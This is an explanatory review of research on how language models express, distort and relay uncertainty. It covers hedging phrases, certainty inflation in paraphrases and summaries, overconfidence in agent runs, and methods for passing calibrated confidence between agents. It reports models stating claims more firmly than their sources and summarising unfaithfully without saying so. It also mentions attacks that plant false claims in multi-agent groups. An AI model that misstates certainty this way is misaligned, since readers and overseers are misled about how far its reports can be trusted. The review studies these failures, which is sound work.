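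Very coarse wording loses information even when it stays well calibrated, as the 1,000 claims from the earlier example show. Suppose the report uses "we assess" for every claim above 50% and "we doubt" for the rest, and the reader interprets these as 75% and 25%. The reader can no longer distinguish the claims at 0.9 from those at 0.6. Of those 800 claims, 75% are true, and 20% of the other 200 are true, so the wording is almost perfectly calibrated. The Brier score still rises from 0.164 to 0.183, almost entirely because discrimination is lost. An executive who needs a probability above 0.8 before acting can no longer act on any of the claims.

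Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many categories each person could use before extra precision stopped helping. Superforecasters averaged about 11. Forecasters with an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning could use more categories than those without it, as could those who worked in teams. Education, numeracy and tests of thinking style predicted almost nothing once the analysis controlled for overall accuracy, so an organisation can't easily defend vague wording on the grounds that its analysts aren't mathematicians. However, the forecasters were volunteers, and the results may not extend to judgments about the distant future because the forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average.

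### The case for vague words

Many intelligence professionals think numerical probabilities sound too precise. Mark Lowenthal, in a textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The US National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise numerical ratings would imply more rigour than it intended.

The tournament data address Lowenthal's question. When the researchers rounded every forecast between 57% and 71% to the middle of that range, erasing the difference between 60% and 70%, scores worsened by 2.3% on average and by 7.0% among superforecasters, so the distinction was informative, though small. Analysts who follow Directive 203 must estimate a rough probability anyway before they can choose a phrase.

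A better argument for vagueness is that it restrains overconfidence. Across all forecasters, rounding slightly improved the median score of forecasts within about 14 points of 0% or 100%. The improvement was larger under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors severely. Language models are often overconfident too, so lowering their 99% claims towards 93% might help. But recalibration could make the same correction without merging claims that deserve different probabilities.

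Kent called his opponents "poets" but admitted that they had one strong point. Many readers are poets too, and exact odds will mean little to them however carefully a writer states them. Kent accepted this but deplored it. Friedman and colleagues can't refute the point because their study didn't test readers. They recommend adding numbers to the words rather than replacing the words, which at least gives both kinds of reader something to use. An organisation could also keep the numbers for its own checks, as some Canadian intelligence analysts did.

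### When a language model chooses the phrase

There is no agreed codebook for translating a language model's phrases into probabilities. A model might still use "probably" in its own consistent way, so that a regular reader could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and measured its internal confidence in a sentence by how little its other answers contradicted that sentence. Then they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

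Within one set of questions, the averages were a reasonable guide to new sentences, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points. Across different sets, the errors were 12 to 29 points. GPT-5's rose from 11 to 26, so a supervisor who had learned how much confidence its "probably" indicates in one kind of task would often misread the word in another. For several models, the same phrase went with higher internal confidence on the question sets where the model was more accurate.

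The phrases were also hard to tell apart. Much of the apparent stability in how most models ranked them across tasks came from the gap between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So a reader can learn something from the presence of a hedge, but often little more from which hedge the model chose. Larger models used their phrases more stably, but with even smaller differences in confidence between them. These results don't measure calibration, because a model that repeats the same mistake counts as confident, but they do mean that the phrase is a poor record of the model's own uncertainty even before a second model rewrites it.

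Human readers add their own variation. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), GPT-5 mini wrote hedged answers in seven languages. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer could express. Their ranges were 22 to 29 points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the weakest phrases higher than other readers did, and Japanese speakers rated the strongest phrases lower.

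Part of that contrast may come from GPT-5 mini, which wrote separate phrases for each language, rather than from the readers. On the other hand, the researchers checked attention by excluding people who gave very low values to strong phrases or very high values to weak ones, which may also have removed some real disagreement.

Terranova and colleagues measured calibration in a second experiment, using 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities for the answer options were the best calibrated. Agreement among repeated answers came next, followed by hedging phrases, which the researchers converted to probabilities using the native speakers' judgments. The percentages the models stated were the worst calibrated. Some were below 25% on questions with four options, even though the option a model considers most likely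 must have a probability of at least 25%.

This result is compatible with the case for numbers because the two studies started with numbers of different quality. The tournament forecasters' numbers were informative, and rounding them lost some of that information. These small and medium-sized models stated poor numbers in the first place, so passing their percentages along unchanged would preserve the error.

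## What happens to doubt when a language model summarises or relays a text?

In the supplier example, a second model condenses the first model's answer before any person reads it. The phrase in that answer is already a rough record of the first model's confidence, and the summary can change the phrase again. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite sentences and found that most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 model calls in a row and found that hedged and emphatic texts ended up sounding almost alike.

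Both groups measured expressed certainty and not calibration, because they didn't check which claims were true.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues tried existing classifiers that score the confidence of one text at a time, but these gave high scores to nearly everything, which made it hard to separate fairly confident sentences from very confident ones. The researchers therefore compared texts in pairs. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, is given the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B" and judges which states its main finding more confidently. It has five possible answers, from "clearly A" through "no clear difference" to "clearly B".

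The researchers ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the texts. They record the weaker answer if both answers favour the same text, and a tie if the answers contradict each other, which happened for 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites that don't end in a tie.

To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of scientific findings and their rewrites, each rating 20. None of the pairs came from the X-ray reports. The raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 between a typical individual and the rest of the group. The judge therefore tracks the average reader better than one more human would, but that standard is easy to meet when raters disagree this much. Its verdict on any one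 sentence may well be wrong, and the results are more trustworthy as rates over hundreds of sentences.

### What a single rewrite does

Belem and colleagues gave five widely used models, most of them small or fast, 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They picked half of the X-ray sentences for sounding uncertain. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a *New York Times* journalist would and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient. One X-ray report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of the image, but the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

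Distortion rates ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4 nano simplified X-ray sentences, to 75.3%, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote science news. Even when models only paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings.

Most of these shifts were slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs where the judge answered "clearly", the distortion rate for news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The best of the older classifiers also gave lower rates for news rewrites, from 29% to 42%. The 75% figure therefore includes every rewrite where a careful judge notices any difference, and far fewer would mislead a reader badly.

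On the scientific texts, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, four models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it, but this may be due to the judge, because the older classifier rated 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases as firmer than the original and only 1.2% as weaker.

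The researchers also tested larger models on two of the tasks. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that sounded firmer or weaker than the original.

| Model | Science news: firmer | Science news: weaker | X-ray paraphrase: firmer | X-ray paraphrase: weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
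| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models inflated certainty in science news less than Haiku did, but Opus was hardly better than Haiku on X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings twice as often as it strengthened them. An organisation that knows only that models inflate certainty could therefore correct in the wrong direction. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

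Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. A model can save words by cutting hedges without losing the main claim, but several models still raised certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites that stayed within one word of the original's length. Some of the firmer wording came from the conventions of science journalism, such as using "discovered" in place of a more tentative verb.

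The test closest to the summarising step in a review chain had models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts or condense each to a single sentence. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. Although the lower overall rate of change is encouraging, the tendency to raise certainty was stronger. The researchers haven't validated this version of the measure against human readers.

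### What repetition adds

Belem and colleagues next had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them firmer after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that sounded weaker stayed roughly flat for every model. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became a statement that the effusions "may be present", and later that they "are present".

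If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of permanently hardening a sentence, 67% would have hardened after five. The actual figure was 40%, so compounding a one-step rate would overstate the damage from a longer chain. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words per 100 words as the scientific findings, so they had more hedging left to lose after the first pass. Belem and colleagues suggest that this might explain the difference but can't show that it does.

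Ghafouri and Ferrara used much longer chains. Each step was a new call to Gemini 3.0 Flash, which received only the previous step's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One source was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details through 100 steps and repeated the whole chain 100 times. On average, about nine details survived, and the article shrank to around 50 words. The city's name always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so half of them were gone after a single relay.

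Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret this as certainty inflation because assertions often remained after their hedges were gone, but the evidence for that is thin. The article contained only two of the hedges they tracked. The claims they tracked separately, such as an objection that the timetable was unrealistic, disappeared just as fast, and losing a hedge doesn't make anyone overconfident about a claim that is lost with it.

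Readers of the relayed version lose a reason to doubt the rest of the article. On four factual questions, people who read the original averaged 81% correct, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan and warned of cost overruns. In a text that set out three views on data privacy, fewer than one view survived on average, and 41% of the final versions no longer acknowledged any trade-off.

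For the convergence experiment, the researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The conclusion was "a tentative observation" in the most hedged text and "mathematical fact" in the most emphatic. They ran 100 chains from each text and scored assertiveness from 0 to 10. The texts' scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and finished within 0.6 points of one another, at around 4.4. The four most hedged texts rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

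About 200 people then read either the original or the relayed versions of one hedged and one assertive text. On a seven-point scale, they rated the relayed versions more credible on average, at 4.4 against 3.8 for the hedged text and 4.3 against 3.4 for the assertive one. They also found the relayed versions' level of confidence more appropriate, although they had no evidence to check it against. Ghafouri and Ferrara had written the originals to sound unusually timid or bold, so a preference for the more moderate versions isn't surprising. But it suggests that a reader at the end of a chain won't notice that the certainty has changed.

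### Why one study finds inflation and the other convergence

Earlier work on repeated rewriting offers a way to fit the two results together. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments by Perez and colleagues in which properties of a text, such as its positivity, drifted towards equilibrium values as models rewrote it. Those researchers estimated the equilibrium by comparing each text's final value with its initial one. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

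final certainty = *e* + *s* × (initial certainty − *e*)

Here *e* is the equilibrium and *s* is the share of the original difference that survives. *s* is 1 for a faithful chain and 0 for a chain that makes every text sound the same. In the sweetener experiment, the five more hedged texts and the five more assertive ones started 3.06 points apart on average and finished 0.25 apart, which gives an *s* of about 0.08. The equilibrium was about 4.4. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found a similar convergence over ten generations of model output and interprets the end point as the model's implicit expectations about language. Filtering the output for quality slowed the convergence.

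On this account, an experiment will show inflation when most of its source texts start below the equilibrium. The sentence experiments fit that fairly well. On scientific findings, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences firmer and 20% to 50% of the most certain ones weaker, so sentences moved towards the middle from both ends. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence that already sounds certain has little room to become firmer. Upward moves still outnumbered downward ones for most models, which suggests an equilibrium somewhat above the typical scientific sentence. The boldest sweetener texts were more emphatic than anything a journal would print, so they had much more room to weaken.

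A model might also tone down a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes summaries that depart from their source without saying so to alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves towards users. Its annotators looked for claims that a summary had weakened. Such a conflict could explain why the phrase "mathematical fact" disappeared. It probably doesn't explain shifts in ordinary scientific sentences, because Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's own view of a claim and whether the model made the claim sound more or less certain.

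The equilibrium probably varies with the subject and the model. Models rarely softened flat statements in X-ray reports, such as "The right lung is clear", so medical text may settle close to plain assertion. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested convergence with one model and one topic, so the assertiveness score of 4.4 may only reflect how firmly Gemini 3.0 Flash writes about sweeteners. They scored assertiveness only at every tenth step, so the experiment doesn't show how far the texts had converged after two or three model calls, which is all a company's review chain might contain.

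### How the two patterns harm a forecast

Convergence makes it hard to discriminate between texts that started out assertive and those that started out hedged. By the end, random variation from one run to the next was larger than the remaining differences between texts, so even a reader who knew how much relaying had shrunk the differences could not reliably recover them by rescaling. The final gap between the two halves was 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a text from the assertive half would end up sounding surer than one from the hedged half only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is close to the flattened chain that labels every claim 0.64.

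Inflation causes overconfidence if the original wording was about right. It also damages discrimination, because it affects only some sentences. In the first example, with its 1,000 claims, if a rewrite hardens 20% of the claims at 0.6 so that readers take them to be at 0.9, the Brier score rises from 0.164 to 0.171. If it hardens 40% of them, the score rises to 0.178, and only 81% of the claims that sound like 0.9 are true. An executive who gains 1 from acting on a true claim and loses 4 from acting on a false one finishes 200 ahead with the original wording, 120 ahead with 20% hardened and 40 ahead with 40% hardened.

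Relabelling the 0.9 claims as 0.81 would recover less than a third of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss comes from reduced discrimination. A jump from 0.6 to 0.9 is bigger than most of the shifts in the sentence experiments, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate the size of its effect.

### Do instructions and settings help?

For the scientific tasks, Belem and colleagues added prompt instructions to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together these cut the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the last instruction roughly balanced the increases and decreases in certainty. This balance would remove much of the average overconfidence, but the certainty of about two in five sentences still changed, so much of the lost discrimination would remain.

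Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and users can reduce the randomness. When the researchers made the models always choose the most probable next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. This would happen if the most probable wording is usually the firmer one and random choice sometimes selects a hedged one instead.

Lowering the randomness setting had nearly the opposite effect in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The paper examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the source, such as a claim about patients in general when the source described only the patients in one study. The lowest randomness setting cut the odds of such a conclusion by 76% compared with a common higher one. Overall, the odds were twice as high for a summary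 as for the original abstract. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, as did 31 of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 89 by LLaMA 3.3.

Asking models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24.

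The two studies used different models and measured different things, since a summary can broaden a claim without stating it more confidently. They give no general reason to raise or lower a model's randomness setting, so an organisation would have to test its own model on its own documents. Some evidence supports instructing the model to preserve the source's level of certainty, but a general request for accuracy can make the summary worse.

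Widening a claim also affects calibration. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, an abstract reported that patients in a joint-replacement trial had more blood clots on aspirin than on enoxaparin. A summary suggested that enoxaparin "is more effective". The broader claim is less likely to be true, because it also requires the result to hold for other patients. If the model copied a probability that was right for the original claim, that probability would be too high for the summary's claim.

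### How human writers compare

People also exaggerate when they pass on scientific findings. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the news stories that followed. Where a study had found only a correlation, 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the press release exaggerated like this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration was already there after the first rewrite, as it was in the models' paraphrases of scientific findings.

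The rate of exaggeration depends on who does the rewriting. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) report that press releases from leading journals exaggerated causal claims in 21% of cases. Scrutiny may also lower the rate, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a later fall in such claims.

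Models did worse than people in both direct comparisons. Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, against 44% to 75% for the five models. This comparison favours the human writers, because the researchers kept only findings whose news version closely matched the original and didn't filter the models' output in this way. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles on this measure, though specialist writers are a demanding benchmark.

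Doubt can survive as a text passes between human writers if an early writer states it explicitly. In the combined data from universities and journals, only about 15% of press releases included a caveat, such as a warning that a correlation might not be causal. The odds that a news story carried a caveat were nine to ten times as high when the press release had one, and press releases with caveats were no less likely to get coverage. Sumner and colleagues observed these patterns rather than testing them in an experiment, so some of the association may come from studies whose weaknesses were obvious enough for journalists to notice on their own.

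## Do confidence scores survive in pipelines of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as running a search, reading the results and searching again. In a pipeline, one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. If a company asks whether a supplier will deliver on time, one agent might find out who makes a key part, and a second might use that name to check whether the maker is still in business.

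Agents in a pipeline usually pass each other an answer and some supporting text. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such systems send no number for how likely the answer is to be correct. The sending model assigned a probability to every word it wrote, but the receiver doesn't get those probabilities. It has to judge reliability from the evidence and the wording, and models often change or drop hedges when they relay a text.

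Researchers have mostly tested agent pipelines without a human editor, manager or approver in the chain, and on questions with known answers that a program can grade immediately. A company asking about a delivery six months away would have to wait for the outcomes it needed to train or check its system.

### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

An agent's confidence can refer to its current step or to the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration separately for each. An agent has step-level calibration if, for example, about 80% of the steps it gives 80% confidence achieve their immediate goal. It has run-level calibration if about 80% of the runs it gives 80% confidence at a certain point go on to complete the task. Run-level calibration has to hold at every point separately, because otherwise underconfidence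 early in a run could cancel out overconfidence later.

As with the earlier chain of judgments about the supplier's missing part, the chance that every step succeeds depends on how the steps are related. Suppose an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same fair coin, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. In general, if two steps succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their outcomes is *ρ*:

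chance that both succeed = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Calibrated step confidences give the success rate of each step but not *ρ*. A run can also succeed despite a failed step if the agent can repeat a search or undo an action.

Lin and colleagues tested run-level calibration on two tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent had at most six steps to answer a question by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In ALFWorld, it had up to 50 steps to complete a chore in a simulated household. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in that step and its probability of eventual success. The gaps in the table are the average forecast of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

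| Model and task | Runs | Average steps | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 3.2 | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 2.7 | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 33.5 | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 38.3 | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models became more overconfident as runs went on, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. Much of this happened because longer runs were more likely to fail, and the forecasts barely reflected that. On HotpotQA, two-thirds of all Qwen's runs succeeded, but only two of the 15 that reached the sixth step did. Its average forecast of success was about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth.

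On ALFWorld, a rule that used only the step number did much better than the models' own forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.168 against Qwen's 0.300, and 0.089 against Llama's 0.595. Llama's forecasts also tended to be higher for runs that failed. A forecast from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run only 29% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Recalibration has to allow for this drift. Using a single recalibration rule for all steps cut Qwen's overall calibration error on HotpotQA from 12.5 points to 2.8, but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged.

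The agents' confidence in single steps did not help identify these errors. ALFWorld includes a planning program that shows whether an action moved the agent further from its goal, so the researchers could grade each step. Both models were underconfident about their steps throughout the run, even late on, when they were overconfident about the outcome. The first wrong step came on average a fifth to a third of the way through, and the models' confidence in it was about 85%. At most a tenth of the runs with a wrong step succeeded.

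Multiplying the steps' confidence scores together can worsen calibration even when the steps are only slightly dependent. In chains of four unrelated questions, multiplication turned calibration errors of 16 to 20 points per answer into errors of 36 to 53 points for the chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, compounded overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the dependence between steps.

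These experiments each ran a single agent, so they can't show whether a pipeline would do better. It might, because models tend to be less confident in answers they don't think are their own.

### Estimating how risk spreads between agents

A common way to judge an answer is by the word probabilities behind it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, found that this can work less well on the final answer of a group of agents than on a single model's answer, even when the group is more accurate. Their method instead scores the whole exchange, as follows:

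- Record the log-probability of every answer that each agent gives in each round. This serves as its confidence.
- When an agent revises its answer after reading others, compare their earlier confidence with its own. The more confident the others were, the more weight the new answer's confidence gets over the agent's old value.
- Average the results over all agents and rounds.

Li and colleagues tested UMAS with GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, on five question sets and with two ways of organising the agents. They measured discrimination as the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. UMAS reached 74% to 75% on average, compared with 63% to 65% for the best existing method. About two-thirds of this gain came from averaging over the whole exchange, and the rest from weighting by the other agents' confidence.

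The method needs no extra model calls, but it needs access to word probabilities. It also treats confidence as a sign of credibility, so it gives too much weight to an agent that is confidently wrong. Longer answers have lower log-probabilities, so some of the gain may come from answer length. Lin and colleagues describe this problem for scores of this kind.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, look at what the receiving agent did with a message. In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, a riskier sender can never lower the estimated risk of the receiver's answer. But a receiver may correct the sender's mistake, or make a correct answer wrong.

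The IE-Prop method first estimates the receiving agent's risk of error from that agent's own uncertainty. A small network then takes a numerical summary of the task, both agents' roles and both their outputs, and produces two adjustments, one for if the sender is right and one for if it is wrong. The method averages these, weighted by the sender's estimated risk of error, and adds the result to the receiver's log-odds of error. The new estimate is then used in the calculation for the next agent.

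Suppose the receiver's own signals suggest a 20% risk of error, and the adjustment to its log-odds of error is −0.5 if the sender was right and +1.5 if the sender was wrong. If the sender's risk of error is 30%, the average adjustment is +0.1 and the receiver's risk rises to 22%. If the sender's risk is 80%, the average adjustment is +1.1 and the receiver's risk rises to 43%. The adjustment for a mistaken sender could be negative if the text showed the receiver correcting the sender.

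In systems of four small Qwen3 agents, IE-Prop improved discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, by about five percentage points on average over PropUQ-MAS. It also beat a more demanding baseline, which used the receiver's text but not the incoming messages, in 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematical and medical questions. In sequential pipelines, carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised discrimination from 63.1% to 65.5%. The gain is consistent, but discrimination remains rather poor.

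IE-Prop needs many past runs in which a person or program has marked every agent's answer as right or wrong. It also needs the receiver's output, so it can help to choose which finished answers to recheck but can't be used to warn the receiver beforehand. Neither group tested calibration. An organisation that wanted to pass on a figure such as "70%" would first have to check these scores against outcomes.

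### A guarantee for every stage at once

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold, and guarantees how often new cases will stay within it. If a pipeline has three stages and each stays within its own threshold 90% of the time, all three may do so only 73% of the time. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, avoids this by setting one threshold for the whole pipeline:

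- Run the pipeline on past cases and give each stage a score that rises with its uncertainty.
- Keep only the highest score in each case. If this is below a threshold, the scores of all the stages are.
- To allow 10% of cases to exceed the threshold, take 1,000 past cases and set it at the 901st-lowest of their highest scores.
- Accept a new case if its highest score is no greater than the threshold.

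The new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,001 cases, so it has at least a 90% chance of passing. This guarantee holds however the stages' errors are related, but it assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of supplier or model could break that assumption.

Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in news text, matches them to known entities and sorts them into types. Separate thresholds kept all three stages within bounds in 86.5% of cases, below the 90% target. The standard correction, which divides the 10% error allowance equally among the stages, reached 93.4%, and PASC reached 96.4%. With a 20% allowance, PASC reached 76.6%, short of the 80% target, while the standard correction reached 88.7%.

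The higher figure at 90% may not be an improvement, because the standard correction already met the target and both methods produced equally short lists of candidate labels. More importantly, Kotte computed the scores from the labels the models preferred, not from the correct ones. The 96.4% is the share of cases in which every stage was confident enough to pass, so a pipeline that was always confident would score 100% even if all its answers were wrong.

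The calculation takes less than a millisecond, but to guarantee correctness, an organisation would need to know the right output of every stage in its past cases. Even then, the result would be a pass or a flag, and the guarantee would hold only on average over all cases. Among the 20% of cases that were hardest for the name-finding stage, only 82% passed. Kotte expects the method to work for language-model agents too but didn't test it on them.

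### Training agents to send and use confidence

MASCAL, a method from Fan and colleagues, adds the missing confidence score to the messages agents pass to each other. Each agent gives its answer, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then chooses a high-confidence or low-confidence marker. The system calculates a probability from how much more likely the model is to choose one marker than the other, and passes it to the next agent with the answer.

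Training rewards an agent for correct answers and separately for accurate probabilities. The reward for a probability is 1 minus its squared error, so an agent does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. Training also adjusts the probability directly towards the known outcome.

The researchers train the sending agent first and then train the receiver on its actual reports, including the mistaken ones. They also measure how much the likelihood of each word in the receiver's output changes when the sender's probability is hidden. Words that depend heavily on that probability count for more in training, which teaches the receiver to use the probability.

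The main baseline has the same arrangement of agents and similar training for correct answers, but no calibration training and no confidence scores in the messages. All the agents started as copies of Qwen3-8B.

| Arrangement | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: MASCAL | Brier score: baseline | Brier score: MASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, one agent hands over to another | 47.5% | 59.0% | 0.450 | 0.195 |
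| Search questions, two agents report to a third | 54.8% | 61.5% | 0.397 | 0.194 |
| Logic questions, one agent reviews another | 73.9% | 76.6% | 0.227 | 0.149 |
| Maths questions, one agent reviews another | 72.9% | 78.7% | 0.261 | 0.082 |

On search questions with a single handover, the baseline pipeline did worse than one agent trained to answer alone, which got 50.5% right. MASCAL's Brier score of 0.195 is better than the roughly 0.24 it would get by stating its average accuracy for every answer, so its probabilities help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

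The researchers hid the confidence score from a trained system to test whether the receiver used it. Accuracy with a single handover fell from 59.0% to 50.0%, and the final Brier score rose from 0.195 to 0.304. These changes probably overstate the confidence score's value, because an agent trained to rely on it may perform poorly without it.

In maths reviews, hiding the confidence score barely changed accuracy (78.7% against 77.4%), but replacing it with a random one cut accuracy to 73.1%. A reviewer can check a mathematical solution from the text alone, but a bad score can still mislead it. When the researchers trained the receiver without the signal that directly adjusts probabilities, accuracy in the three-agent search system fell to 51.8%, below the baseline that sends no confidence scores. An organisation should therefore check a model's stated probabilities before passing them to other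 agents.

Fan and colleagues then ran the agents trained on one handover in longer chains. Accuracy fell to 38% with two handovers and 20% with three. They describe the Brier scores as stable, at 0.190 and 0.174, but at 20% accuracy, stating the base rate for every answer would score 0.161, so MASCAL's probabilities did worse than a constant with three handovers. They still discriminated between right and wrong answers, with a right answer having higher confidence than a wrong one about 76% of the time. The remaining fault is in calibration, so a rule fitted to outcomes from chains of that length could probably correct much of it.

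Most of the work the method requires is in training. The search system used nearly 13,000 questions with known answers, and the receiving agent attempted each of its questions eight times in each of three passes. The system's owner must also be able to retrain the models and read their internal preferences. When the agents instead wrote their confidence as text, the Brier score with one handover was 0.302. Fan and colleagues note that they tested only fixed roles, copies of one model, and answers that are simply right or wrong.

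A less demanding design compares two probabilities for the same claim. *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (Essam, Wael and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for car software in which one agent records its confidence that a software requirement follows from a system requirement. A later agent scores the same link, and if the two scores differ widely, the pipeline creates a conflict record for a human to review. The comparison can't reveal errors that both agents make with equal confidence.

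### Do agents make one another overconfident?

If agents repeatedly read one another's answers, a confident mistake could spread until the whole group agrees on it. Jamshidi (2026) modelled this process in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* and had six agents, built on three recent models, exchange answers to 1,317 factual questions over five rounds.

A central finding, that confident claims travel further, is built into the experiment as an assumption. The formula for the probability that one agent's output reaches another makes that probability rise with the sender's confidence. Jamshidi also uses these assumed probabilities to calculate the "reproduction number", which is meant to show how many further errors each error causes, so that result is built in too.

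The measured results are less alarming. Without an attack, the rate of false claims fell slightly over the five rounds, to 0.94 times its initial level. It grew, by factors of 1.12 to 1.45, only when an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the program that checks them. Jamshidi also tracked what the paper calls false confidence over the first two rounds of each attack. In groups with no defence, it rose from 0.60 to 0.64 when the checking program was corrupted and fell in the other two attacks.

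Average confidence was below accuracy in every scenario, so the groups were underconfident on this measure. The gap was about 8 points without an attack (0.907 confidence, 0.986 accuracy) and 5 to 8 points under attack. Jamshidi's defence, which reduces trust in unreliable agents and can exclude them, improved accuracy but lowered confidence, so the gap under attack widened to 14–17 points. An average can still hide overconfidence about particular false claims.

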